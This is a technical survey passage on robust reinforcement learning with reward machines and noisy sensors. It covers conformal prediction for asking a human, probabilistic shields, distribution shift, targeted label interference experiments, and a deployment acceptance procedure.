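| Agent | Return | Took the right route | Return on longer tasks | Took the right route on longer tasks |
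|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate query policy | 1.13 | 95% | 1.07 | 87% |
| Queries at every step | 0.99 | 65% | 0.91 | 55% |
| One policy for moving and querying | 1.01 | 50% | 0.68 | 33% |
| Treats the likeliest event as true | 0.99 | 49% | 0.96 | 48% |

The agent that queried at every step learned to protect itself by avoiding empty cells. It entered fewer than one per episode on average, compared with about nine for the agent with a separate query policy. Avoiding them limited its choice of paths. On tasks of the length used in training, the differences in how often agents took the right route were statistically significant, but the differences in return were not.

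The experiment shows that an agent can learn when to query if needless queries count against it. It doesn't show that the agent would discover the harm of repeated false alarms by itself, because the 10% failure rule built that harm into the experiment. The detector was also exact everywhere except in the special cell, and the tasks contained no events the agent had to avoid.

In a second simulation, a robot arm with a camera inspected pipes and a meter, and its next steps depended on whether the meter reading was normal. The agent with a separate query policy again adapted best to the detector's quality. Hatanaka and colleagues also demonstrated the system with a person as the detector, who steered the camera with a mouse to inspect the equipment whenever the query policy called for a judgement.

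### Deciding when to ask a person

A person's time is expensive, so a robot should ask only when its own judgement is too uncertain. Conformal prediction is a way to set this limit without trusting the model's probabilities. It turns the model's scores into a set of labels that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The designer proceeds as follows:

1. Choose an acceptable error rate α and collect n labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
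2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. High scores are bad.
3. Sort the scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call this score q.
4. For each new case, form the set of all labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 cases and α = 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 0.75, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.25 to enter the set. If the model gives a piece of ore a 0.6 probability of being gold and 0.4 of being pyrite, the set contains both labels and the robot asks. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the set contains only gold and the robot acts on that label.

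The guarantee assumes that the new case comes from the same source as the 99 others. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so with a probability of at least 0.9 it is no higher than q and the set contains the true label. The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more questions.

However, the 90% is an average over all cases. The set may contain the truth 97% of the time by day and only 70% at night. The error rate can also be higher than α when the robot acts alone. If the robot asks in 40% of cases and the set always contains the truth in those cases, all the errors fall in the other 60%, where the robot is wrong one time in six.

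Errors also add up over a task. If a robot makes ten decisions and the errors are independent, sets that each contain the correct label 90% of the time will all contain it only 35% of the time. Setting α to 0.01 for each decision raises this to at least 90%, but the method then needs at least 99 labelled cases before it can rule out any label. Calibrating on whole episodes, with each scored by its worst step, is another option, and it also avoids treating neighbouring frames as separate cases.

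*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies the method to robots that plan with a language model. The language model lists several possible next steps and scores each one. If the conformal set contains only one step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose. For example, a robot that is told to put the bowl in the microwave, and sees a metal bowl and a plastic one, should ask which to use. The guarantee assumes that the language model is given a correct description of the scene, so it covers doubt about what the person wants but not errors in perception.

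*When to Make a Decision* (2026) addresses doubt about both the instruction and the scene. Its example is a robot told to collect all the mugs in an unfamiliar room, which will fail if it starts before it has seen them all. The paper proposes a system that judges whether the robot has enough information for the task and, if not, moves its base, head or hand to find out more. The system also includes a module for consulting the user. The design is conceptual, so it does not yet show that such a robot would ask at the right moments.

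Conformal prediction does not account for the seriousness of a mistake, so mislabelling a worthless stone counts the same as mislabelling a red light unless the designer chooses a different α for each. A value-of-information calculation does include the harm from mistakes, but it is reliable only if the probabilities are right. A designer with well-calibrated probabilities should therefore compare the burden of asking a question with the expected harm from an error. A designer with an unreliable model but a representative set of labelled cases is safer using conformal sets.

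### Shields that lower the probability of unsafe actions

Sometimes the agent can neither look again nor ask in time. A shield is a component that monitors the agent's actions and stops it from taking unsafe ones. Most shields need a definite verdict on each action, which a noisy sensor cannot provide. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced the verdict with a probability. If π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s, the shielded policy is

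π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s),

where P(safe | s) is the average of P(safe | s, a) over the policy's actions. An action that is safer than average becomes more likely, and one that is less safe becomes less likely.

The designer writes safety rules in ProbLog, a language that combines logic with probabilities, and a neural network supplies the probability of each fact. In one example, the network gives a 0.8 probability of an obstacle in front of a car, 0.2 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9, so accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The table shows the full example, assuming that steering into an obstacle always causes a crash and that the other two actions are safe.

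| Action | Original policy | Probability of safety | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.19 |

The shield raises the overall probability of safety from 0.52 to 0.68. Yang and colleagues prove that it never lowers this probability. If X is the probability that an action drawn from the original policy is safe, the original policy's overall probability of safety is E[X] and the shielded policy's is E[X²]/E[X], which is at least as large because the variance of X cannot be negative.

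But accelerating is still the most likely action. It would be safer in this case to use a shield that rejected every action with a safety below 0.9, which would leave only braking and doing nothing. Yang and colleagues object to such shields mainly because they can disrupt learning. The learning algorithm usually updates the original policy as if that policy had chosen the actions itself, although the shield had filtered them, so the agent may fail to find the best policy even with perfect safety information. Yang and colleagues train the shielded policy directly, and prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect.

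When the information is uncertain, the agent can still take unsafe actions and may earn high rewards for them. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty with an adjustable weight, −log P(safe | s), computed for the shielded policy. In their experiments, the shield and the penalty worked well only together, and agents trained with both learned safer and more rewarding policies than agents trained with the other shields they tested.

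The main objection to shielding is that it relies on the sensor's probabilities being accurate. The proof that shielding never reduces safety measures safety by the shield's own estimates, not by the true frequency of crashes. Suppose there is an obstacle in front of the car, but the network gives it a probability of 0. The shield then treats accelerating as perfectly safe and raises the probability of accelerating from 0.50 to 0.57. The shield estimates that the resulting policy is safe with probability 0.92, but the true probability is 0.41, slightly worse than the 0.43 without a shield.

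Yang and colleagues reply that perfect sensors are an unrealistic assumption, and that a shield which uses probabilities can at least respond to the doubt a sensor reports. This is a good argument against shields that ignore doubt, but using probabilities doesn't help when the sensor is confidently wrong. The penalty doesn't help either, since it uses the same probabilities. It could even make matters worse if training also adjusts the obstacle network, because training can then lower the penalty by making the network report fewer obstacles. Keeping that network fixed, or continuing to train it on labelled obstacles, would prevent this.

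*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) keeps the formula but describes its result more narrowly, as the probability of safety according to the written rules and the description of the state. It also notes that a shield can look several steps ahead only if its rules describe how the situation will develop, and that these rules can be cumbersome to write exactly. A car that needs three steps to stop gets little protection from a shield that checks only the next step.

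Low probabilities matter most when a designer checks the calibration of a shield's sensor, because an obstacle to which the network gives a probability of 0.01 barely affects the shield's decisions. If obstacles are present in 10% of those cases, the shield treats accelerating as 99% safe when it is 91% safe.

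## Deploying the policy when conditions and errors change

Beliefs, thresholds and shields all rely on error rates measured before deployment. In use, the agent's model may make more errors than it did in training, or different ones. The damage these errors do depends on which errors the policy encountered during training.

### Three cases

| | Exact labels in training, noisy ones at deployment | The same noisy model in both | A model that gets worse after deployment |
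|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy could learn | To trust every label | Which situations produce unreliable labels, and how to avoid them | Habits that suit the old errors |
| What fails first | Task tracking, at the first wrong label that moves the reward machine | Long episodes and rare situations | Beliefs and thresholds that assume the old error rates |
| How it shows | Wrong goals or endless wandering in tasks the agent had mastered | Low true returns, already visible in training | Confident judgements that turn out to be wrong |

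An agent trained with exact labels has no reason to learn caution. In Colour Matching, Li and colleagues' agents learned to move closer to a pillar, where their models' predictions were more certain. With exact labels, a touch at the edge of the range would have counted just as reliably, so moving closer would have earned no extra reward.

Training on noisy readings does not guarantee good performance. In Parac and colleagues' experiments, the ISA agents trained on noisy readings and still did badly, partly because they tracked a single task state instead of a belief over possible states.

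None of these experiments varies training noise and deployment noise separately. Li and colleagues and Parac and colleagues gave each agent the same kind of errors throughout, while Nodari and Cerutti added errors only after training. A calculation shows what an experiment that varied both would measure. Suppose a robot sorts lumps of ore, half of them gold. It takes a fixed, odd number of detector readings for each lump and goes with the majority. A correct decision adds 1 to the return, and each reading subtracts 0.02. If errors are independent, the best policy takes one reading when the detector is exact, three when each reading is wrong 10% of the time, and five when each is wrong 30% of the time. The table shows each policy's average return per lump under other conditions.

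| Detector in training | Deployed: exact | Deployed: 10% wrong | Deployed: 30% wrong | Deployed: 30% wrong, same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (one reading) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 10% wrong (three readings) | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 30% wrong (five readings) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Training with the right errors helps, but most of the fall from 0.98 to 0.74 comes from the noise itself, which no training can remove. In the last column, the detector repeats its first answer for the same lump, so extra readings add no information. The policy trained on 30% independent errors then does worse than the one trained without errors. Artificial noise added to training needs to match the pattern of the real errors as well as their rate.

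### What happens to agents trained on exact labels

In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti trained ten agents in each of two grid worlds, using a form of Q-learning that keeps separate action values for each state of the reward machine. In both worlds, the agent sees only the room it is in. In CookieWorld, it presses a button to make a cookie appear in one of two other rooms, then has to find and eat it. In SymbolWorld, it reads an instruction about which symbol to collect and where, and fails if it collects a wrong one.

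The agents succeeded in every test episode when the labels were exact. Nodari and Cerutti then altered a fraction of the labels, either replacing one item with a random event or deleting it. They ran each agent for 1,000 episodes at each noise level.

| Labels altered | CookieWorld: success | CookieWorld: steps to success | SymbolWorld: success | SymbolWorld: steps to success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
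| 0% | 100% | 36 | 100% | 19 |
| 1% | 98.3% | 36 | 99.9% | 19 |
| 10% | 84.2% | 37 | 99.3% | 19 |
| 30% | 61.4% | 41 | 96.6% | 20 |
| 50% | 45.2% | 45 | 92.9% | 22 |

Most altered labels did no lasting harm. At the 1% level, about 30% of 36-step episodes contain at least one altered label, yet fewer than 2% of the CookieWorld episodes failed. The reward machine has no transition for many of the altered labels, and the robot often receives the correct label a step later.

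SymbolWorld's apparent robustness depends on how the noise works. An instruction label gives the room the robot is in, the symbol, and where to collect it. There are 13 possible events, so a random swap turns one valid instruction into another about one time in ten. With 30% noise, roughly 3% of first readings should therefore be valid but wrong, which is close to the 3.4% of episodes that failed. A vision model that confused two of the symbols could cause far more failures at the same overall error rate, because all its errors would produce valid instructions.

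All the SymbolWorld failures came from collecting a wrong symbol. As Nodari and Cerutti explain, a single wrong label when the robot reads its instruction moves the machine into the state for a different goal. Even if every later label is correct, the robot pursues that goal to the end.

The two kinds of failure also look different to a supervisor. Failed CookieWorld episodes ran to the 500-step limit, while successful ones took about 41 steps at 30% noise, so a supervisor who tracked episode length could step in early. In SymbolWorld, failed and successful episodes both lasted about 21 steps, so a supervisor would notice the failure only by comparing the symbol with the original instruction.

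### How small error rates add up

An agent may consult its model hundreds of times in an episode, so even a low error rate adds up. If errors are independent and the false-positive rate per step is a, the probability of at least one false "done" in n steps is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false report in 100 steps is 63% if the false-report rate is 1% per step, and 99% if it is 5%. To keep that chance below 5%, the model can make at most about one false report in 2,000 steps on average.

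Correlation between errors changes these figures. Suppose the model makes a new judgement only every ten steps, perhaps because the view changes that often, and repeats it in between. If each new judgement has a 1% chance of being a false report, a hundred steps contain only ten chances of one, and the probability of at least one falls to 10%. If one judgement lasts the whole episode, the probability is 1%.

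Correlated errors therefore seem preferable, but they also defeat the usual precaution of waiting for confirmation. The table gives the probability of a false completion within 100 steps for a tracker that accepts the first report of "done" and for one that needs two in a row.

| Pattern of errors | One report, 1% rate | One report, 5% rate | Two in a row, 1% rate | Two in a row, 5% rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
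| Independent at every step | 63% | 99% | 1% | 21% |
| Fresh judgement every ten steps | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% |
| One judgement for the whole episode | 1% | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Requiring a second report to confirm the first removes nearly all the risk at the 1% rate if errors are independent, but none of it if errors last ten steps, because the second report repeats the same error. A designer who tests only with independent errors would reject the simple tracker for the wrong reason and then trust the tracker that requires confirmation too much. When errors last ten steps, the two reports should come at least ten steps apart or from different viewpoints.

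Requiring confirmation can also make the agent miss more real completions. Suppose the model detects a real completion 90% of the time and the agent can check only twice. Requiring both checks to report completion lowers the detection rate to 81% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 90% if the two checks always agree.

### Where the shift comes from

The data an agent sees at deployment can differ from its model's training data because the policy leads it into situations that were rare in that data, or because the world or the sensor changes.

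When only the policy's behaviour changes, the model is as accurate as before in each kind of situation, but the mix of situations changes. Suppose a classifier is wrong in 2% of open views and 20% of views close to an object. If random behaviour produces close views 5% of the time, the overall error rate is 2.9%. A trained policy that spends 60% of its time close to objects raises the overall rate to 12.8%. The designer can label some of the policy's episodes and retrain the classifier on them. If this reduces the error rate in close views to 3%, the overall rate falls to 2.6%.

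Now suppose the lens gets dirty a month after deployment. The policy's training episodes contain no pictures taken through a dirty lens, so retraining the model on them cannot prepare it for the dirt, however many the designer labelled. The designer can simulate foreseeable changes, for example by blurring or darkening the training images. For other changes, somebody has to collect and label live data after the change. The fine-tuning that Li and colleagues used in Traffic Light and Kitchen has the same limit. It kept the models up to date as the policy changed, but it needed true labels throughout, and the environments never changed.

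Separate error rates for each kind of situation help to identify why the classifier's errors have increased. If the rates for open and close views are the same as before and only the shares of those views have changed, the policy's behaviour is responsible. If the classifier makes more errors within the same kind of view, the world or the sensor has probably changed. An average over all views would not distinguish these cases because it would rise in both.

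External change is especially harmful when a formula contains the old error rates. Parac and colleagues note that they do not update their sensor model as new information becomes available. When their coffee sensor fires, the probability of coffee is 0.65, given a sensitivity and specificity of 0.99. If wear lowers the specificity to 0.95, the correct probability is only 0.27, but the robot would go on using 0.65. It would also make this overestimate more often, because false alarms would be five times as frequent.

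The robot could notice this change without true labels. If it visits all cells equally often, the sensor fires in about 2.8% of steps before it wears and 6.7% after. A higher firing rate gives the designer a good reason to check the sensor, but it does not prove a fault, because somebody may have installed more coffee machines or the policy may have changed the robot's route.

### Calibration after a change

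A model's stated probabilities can become unreliable even when it still separates most cases correctly. In 2019, Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues showed this for classifiers in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. As they corrupted the test data more heavily, accuracy and calibration got worse, and temperature scaling fitted on clean data lost much of its benefit. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, held up best.

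The vision-language models described earlier, which judge robots, can have the same weakness. Their good calibration on a familiar robot arm did not carry over to other laboratories, so a designer who tested them only on that arm would not have found the problem.

One kind of change has a simple remedy. Suppose a model is calibrated on attempts of which half succeed, and the policy then improves until 80% succeed. If successes and failures otherwise look the same as before, the correct odds of success are

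model's odds × (new odds of success ÷ old odds of success).

The odds of success have risen from 1 to 4, so the model's odds must be multiplied by 4. When the model returns 0.7, its odds are 2.33, and the corrected odds are 9.33, which is a probability of 0.90. The designer needs only the new success rate to make this correction. A dirty lens is harder to correct for because it changes what successes and failures look like, and the designer can measure that change only with new labelled cases.

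Conformal prediction has the same problem, because its guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the calibration data. Suppose a robot uses sets that contain the true label 90% of the time, with calibration data collected only by day. If 20% of its live cases occur at night, the 90% guarantee holds only for the daytime cases, so the overall guarantee falls to 72%. If the model becomes less confident in the dark, the sets grow and the robot asks more questions, which at least draws attention to the change. But the robot will continue without asking for help if the model is wrong and still confident.

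### Deliberate interference

Random errors rarely fall on the most important label of an episode, but an attacker can time an error to hit it. In *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari compared random errors with targeted interference in CookieWorld, SymbolWorld and the harder Keys World. He also compared ordinary agents with agents trained with reward shaping, which gives small extra rewards for progress through the reward machine. All the agents had trained with exact labels.

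The table gives the share of episodes that failed, first for ordinary agents and then for shaped agents. The targeted interference hid the label for one important transition, either the first time it occurred or every time.

| Interference | CookieWorld | Keys World | SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of labels randomly falsified | 39% / 37% | 48% / 50% | 3% / 3% |
| Items missing at random from 30% of labels | 6% / 6% | 32% / 34% | 0% / 0% |
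| Important label hidden briefly | 0% / 0% | 66% / 1–4% | 0% / 0% |
| Important label hidden every time | 100% / 100% | 100% / 57% | 12% / 11% |

False labels did more harm than missing labels in all three environments. A robot that misses a true event may get another chance to register it, but a false event can move the machine into a state it cannot return from.

The 66% result is the most striking because the interference affected less than 0.3% of the labels. In an episode that reaches the 500-step limit, one label is 0.2% of the total. An alarm based only on the share of unusual labels would almost certainly miss the interference.

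The evidence is limited, however. In Keys World, only one of the ten ordinary agents learned the task well enough to test, so the comparison is between that agent and the average of ten shaped agents. The difference may reflect that agent's peculiarities as much as the benefit of shaping.

Reward shaping is the only defence Nodari tested in these experiments. It gave little or no protection against random errors but considerable protection against some targeted ones. In a further CookieWorld test, where the interference hid the robot's knowledge that it was in an empty room, the failure rate fell from 80% to about 20% with shaping. Nodari suggests that shaped agents leave less time for interference to take effect. Shaping did not help in CookieWorld when the robot could never learn that it had pressed the button, because no policy could then move the machine to the next stage.

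When the interference hid the button press only once, the CookieWorld robot never failed, because it could step away and press the button again. SymbolWorld has nine possible instructions, so hiding one of them affected only about one episode in nine.

A designer can give a reward machine more than one chance to register an event by using a condition that stays true after the event. A reward machine that advances on "the robot is holding coffee" can register the coffee at any later step while the robot still holds it, whereas one that advances on "the robot has just picked up coffee" can register it only at the step when the pickup happens. The longer-lasting condition protects against missed labels, but it also allows more steps in which a false positive can occur, so it suits a model with a very low false-positive rate.

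Belief updating protects less well against deliberately altered labels than against ordinary noise. Its formulas assume that a sensor's errors occur at the measured rate, but an attacker who chooses which labels to alter can change that rate. Requiring an independent check before any step that cannot be undone forces the attacker to fool two systems at once. The check could be a scale that weighs the cup or a second sensor on separate wiring.

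### An acceptance procedure

The tests below start before deployment and continue while the agent works. The designer should set the pass marks in advance, since it is tempting to excuse a poor result afterwards.

1. Test the exact policy that will run. In Keys World, most of Nodari's ordinary agents had learned to walk into a wall at certain points in the hallway. In training, random exploratory moves soon freed them, so their learning curves looked acceptable. Without those moves, the agents succeeded only about 30% of the time. Nothing about the labels had changed.

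2. Replay logged episodes with the measured errors added. For each proposition, the designer takes true labels from the logs, adds false reports and misses at their measured rates, and checks how often the tracked task state ends up wrong. Repeating this at two and five times the measured rates shows how much room there is for the model to get worse. A replay tests only the tracking, because a policy with a different belief would have acted differently. The same errors therefore also have to go into a simulator or supervised trial runs.

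3. Repeat the test with correlated errors. One simple method is to hold each error until the view changes. It is better to reuse the stretches of wrong judgements that the model produced in real recordings, which keep their natural length and timing.

4. Change one label at a time. For every step of a few typical episodes, the designer alters a single label and records whether the agent recovers. A 36-step episode with six propositions needs only 216 runs. The labels that cause lasting failures are the ones that deserve a second sensor or a human check. Random noise could take thousands of episodes to find them.

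5. Decide how much evidence is enough. If 59 independent test episodes contain no false completion, the designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. For a limit of 1%, it takes 299 episodes. These figures apply only to conditions like those in the test.

6. Set a fallback. The agent might stop, ask a person, or repeat the last stage of the task, depending on which is safe. For tasks like CookieWorld, a time limit is a good trigger. At 30% noise, 61% of attempts succeeded. If the agent gave up early on a stalled attempt, reset its reward machine and tried once more, it would succeed about 85% of the time, provided the two attempts were independent. A time limit would be useless in SymbolWorld, where the robot should read the instruction a second time before it collects anything.

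7. Audit a random sample of live judgements. Suppose the model is normally wrong in 2% of cases, and a person checks 20 judgements a day. In a normal week, the 140 checks should find about three errors. If the error rate rises to 10%, they should find about 14. An alarm at eight errors would go off by mistake in fewer than 1% of weeks and would catch the rise within a week about 97% of the time. Since most steps contain no important event, the auditor should sample the judgements that moved the reward machine more heavily and report their error rate separately.

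8. Compare final beliefs with true outcomes. The average error that tells Prob-IRM when to learn a new reward machine can also serve as an alarm after deployment, for any episodes whose outcome somebody checks. An agent that normally gives the truth a probability of 0.8 scores about 0.22, so a rise towards Prob-IRM's threshold of 0.6 is easy to see.

9. Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw. If the model still ranks cases well and only its probabilities are off, recalibration on live labelled data may be enough. If it no longer separates the cases, it needs retraining or a better sensor, and the agent should use its fallback until then. Either repair changes the inputs of a policy that learned to work with the old model. The repaired system therefore has to pass the earlier tests again before it returns to work.
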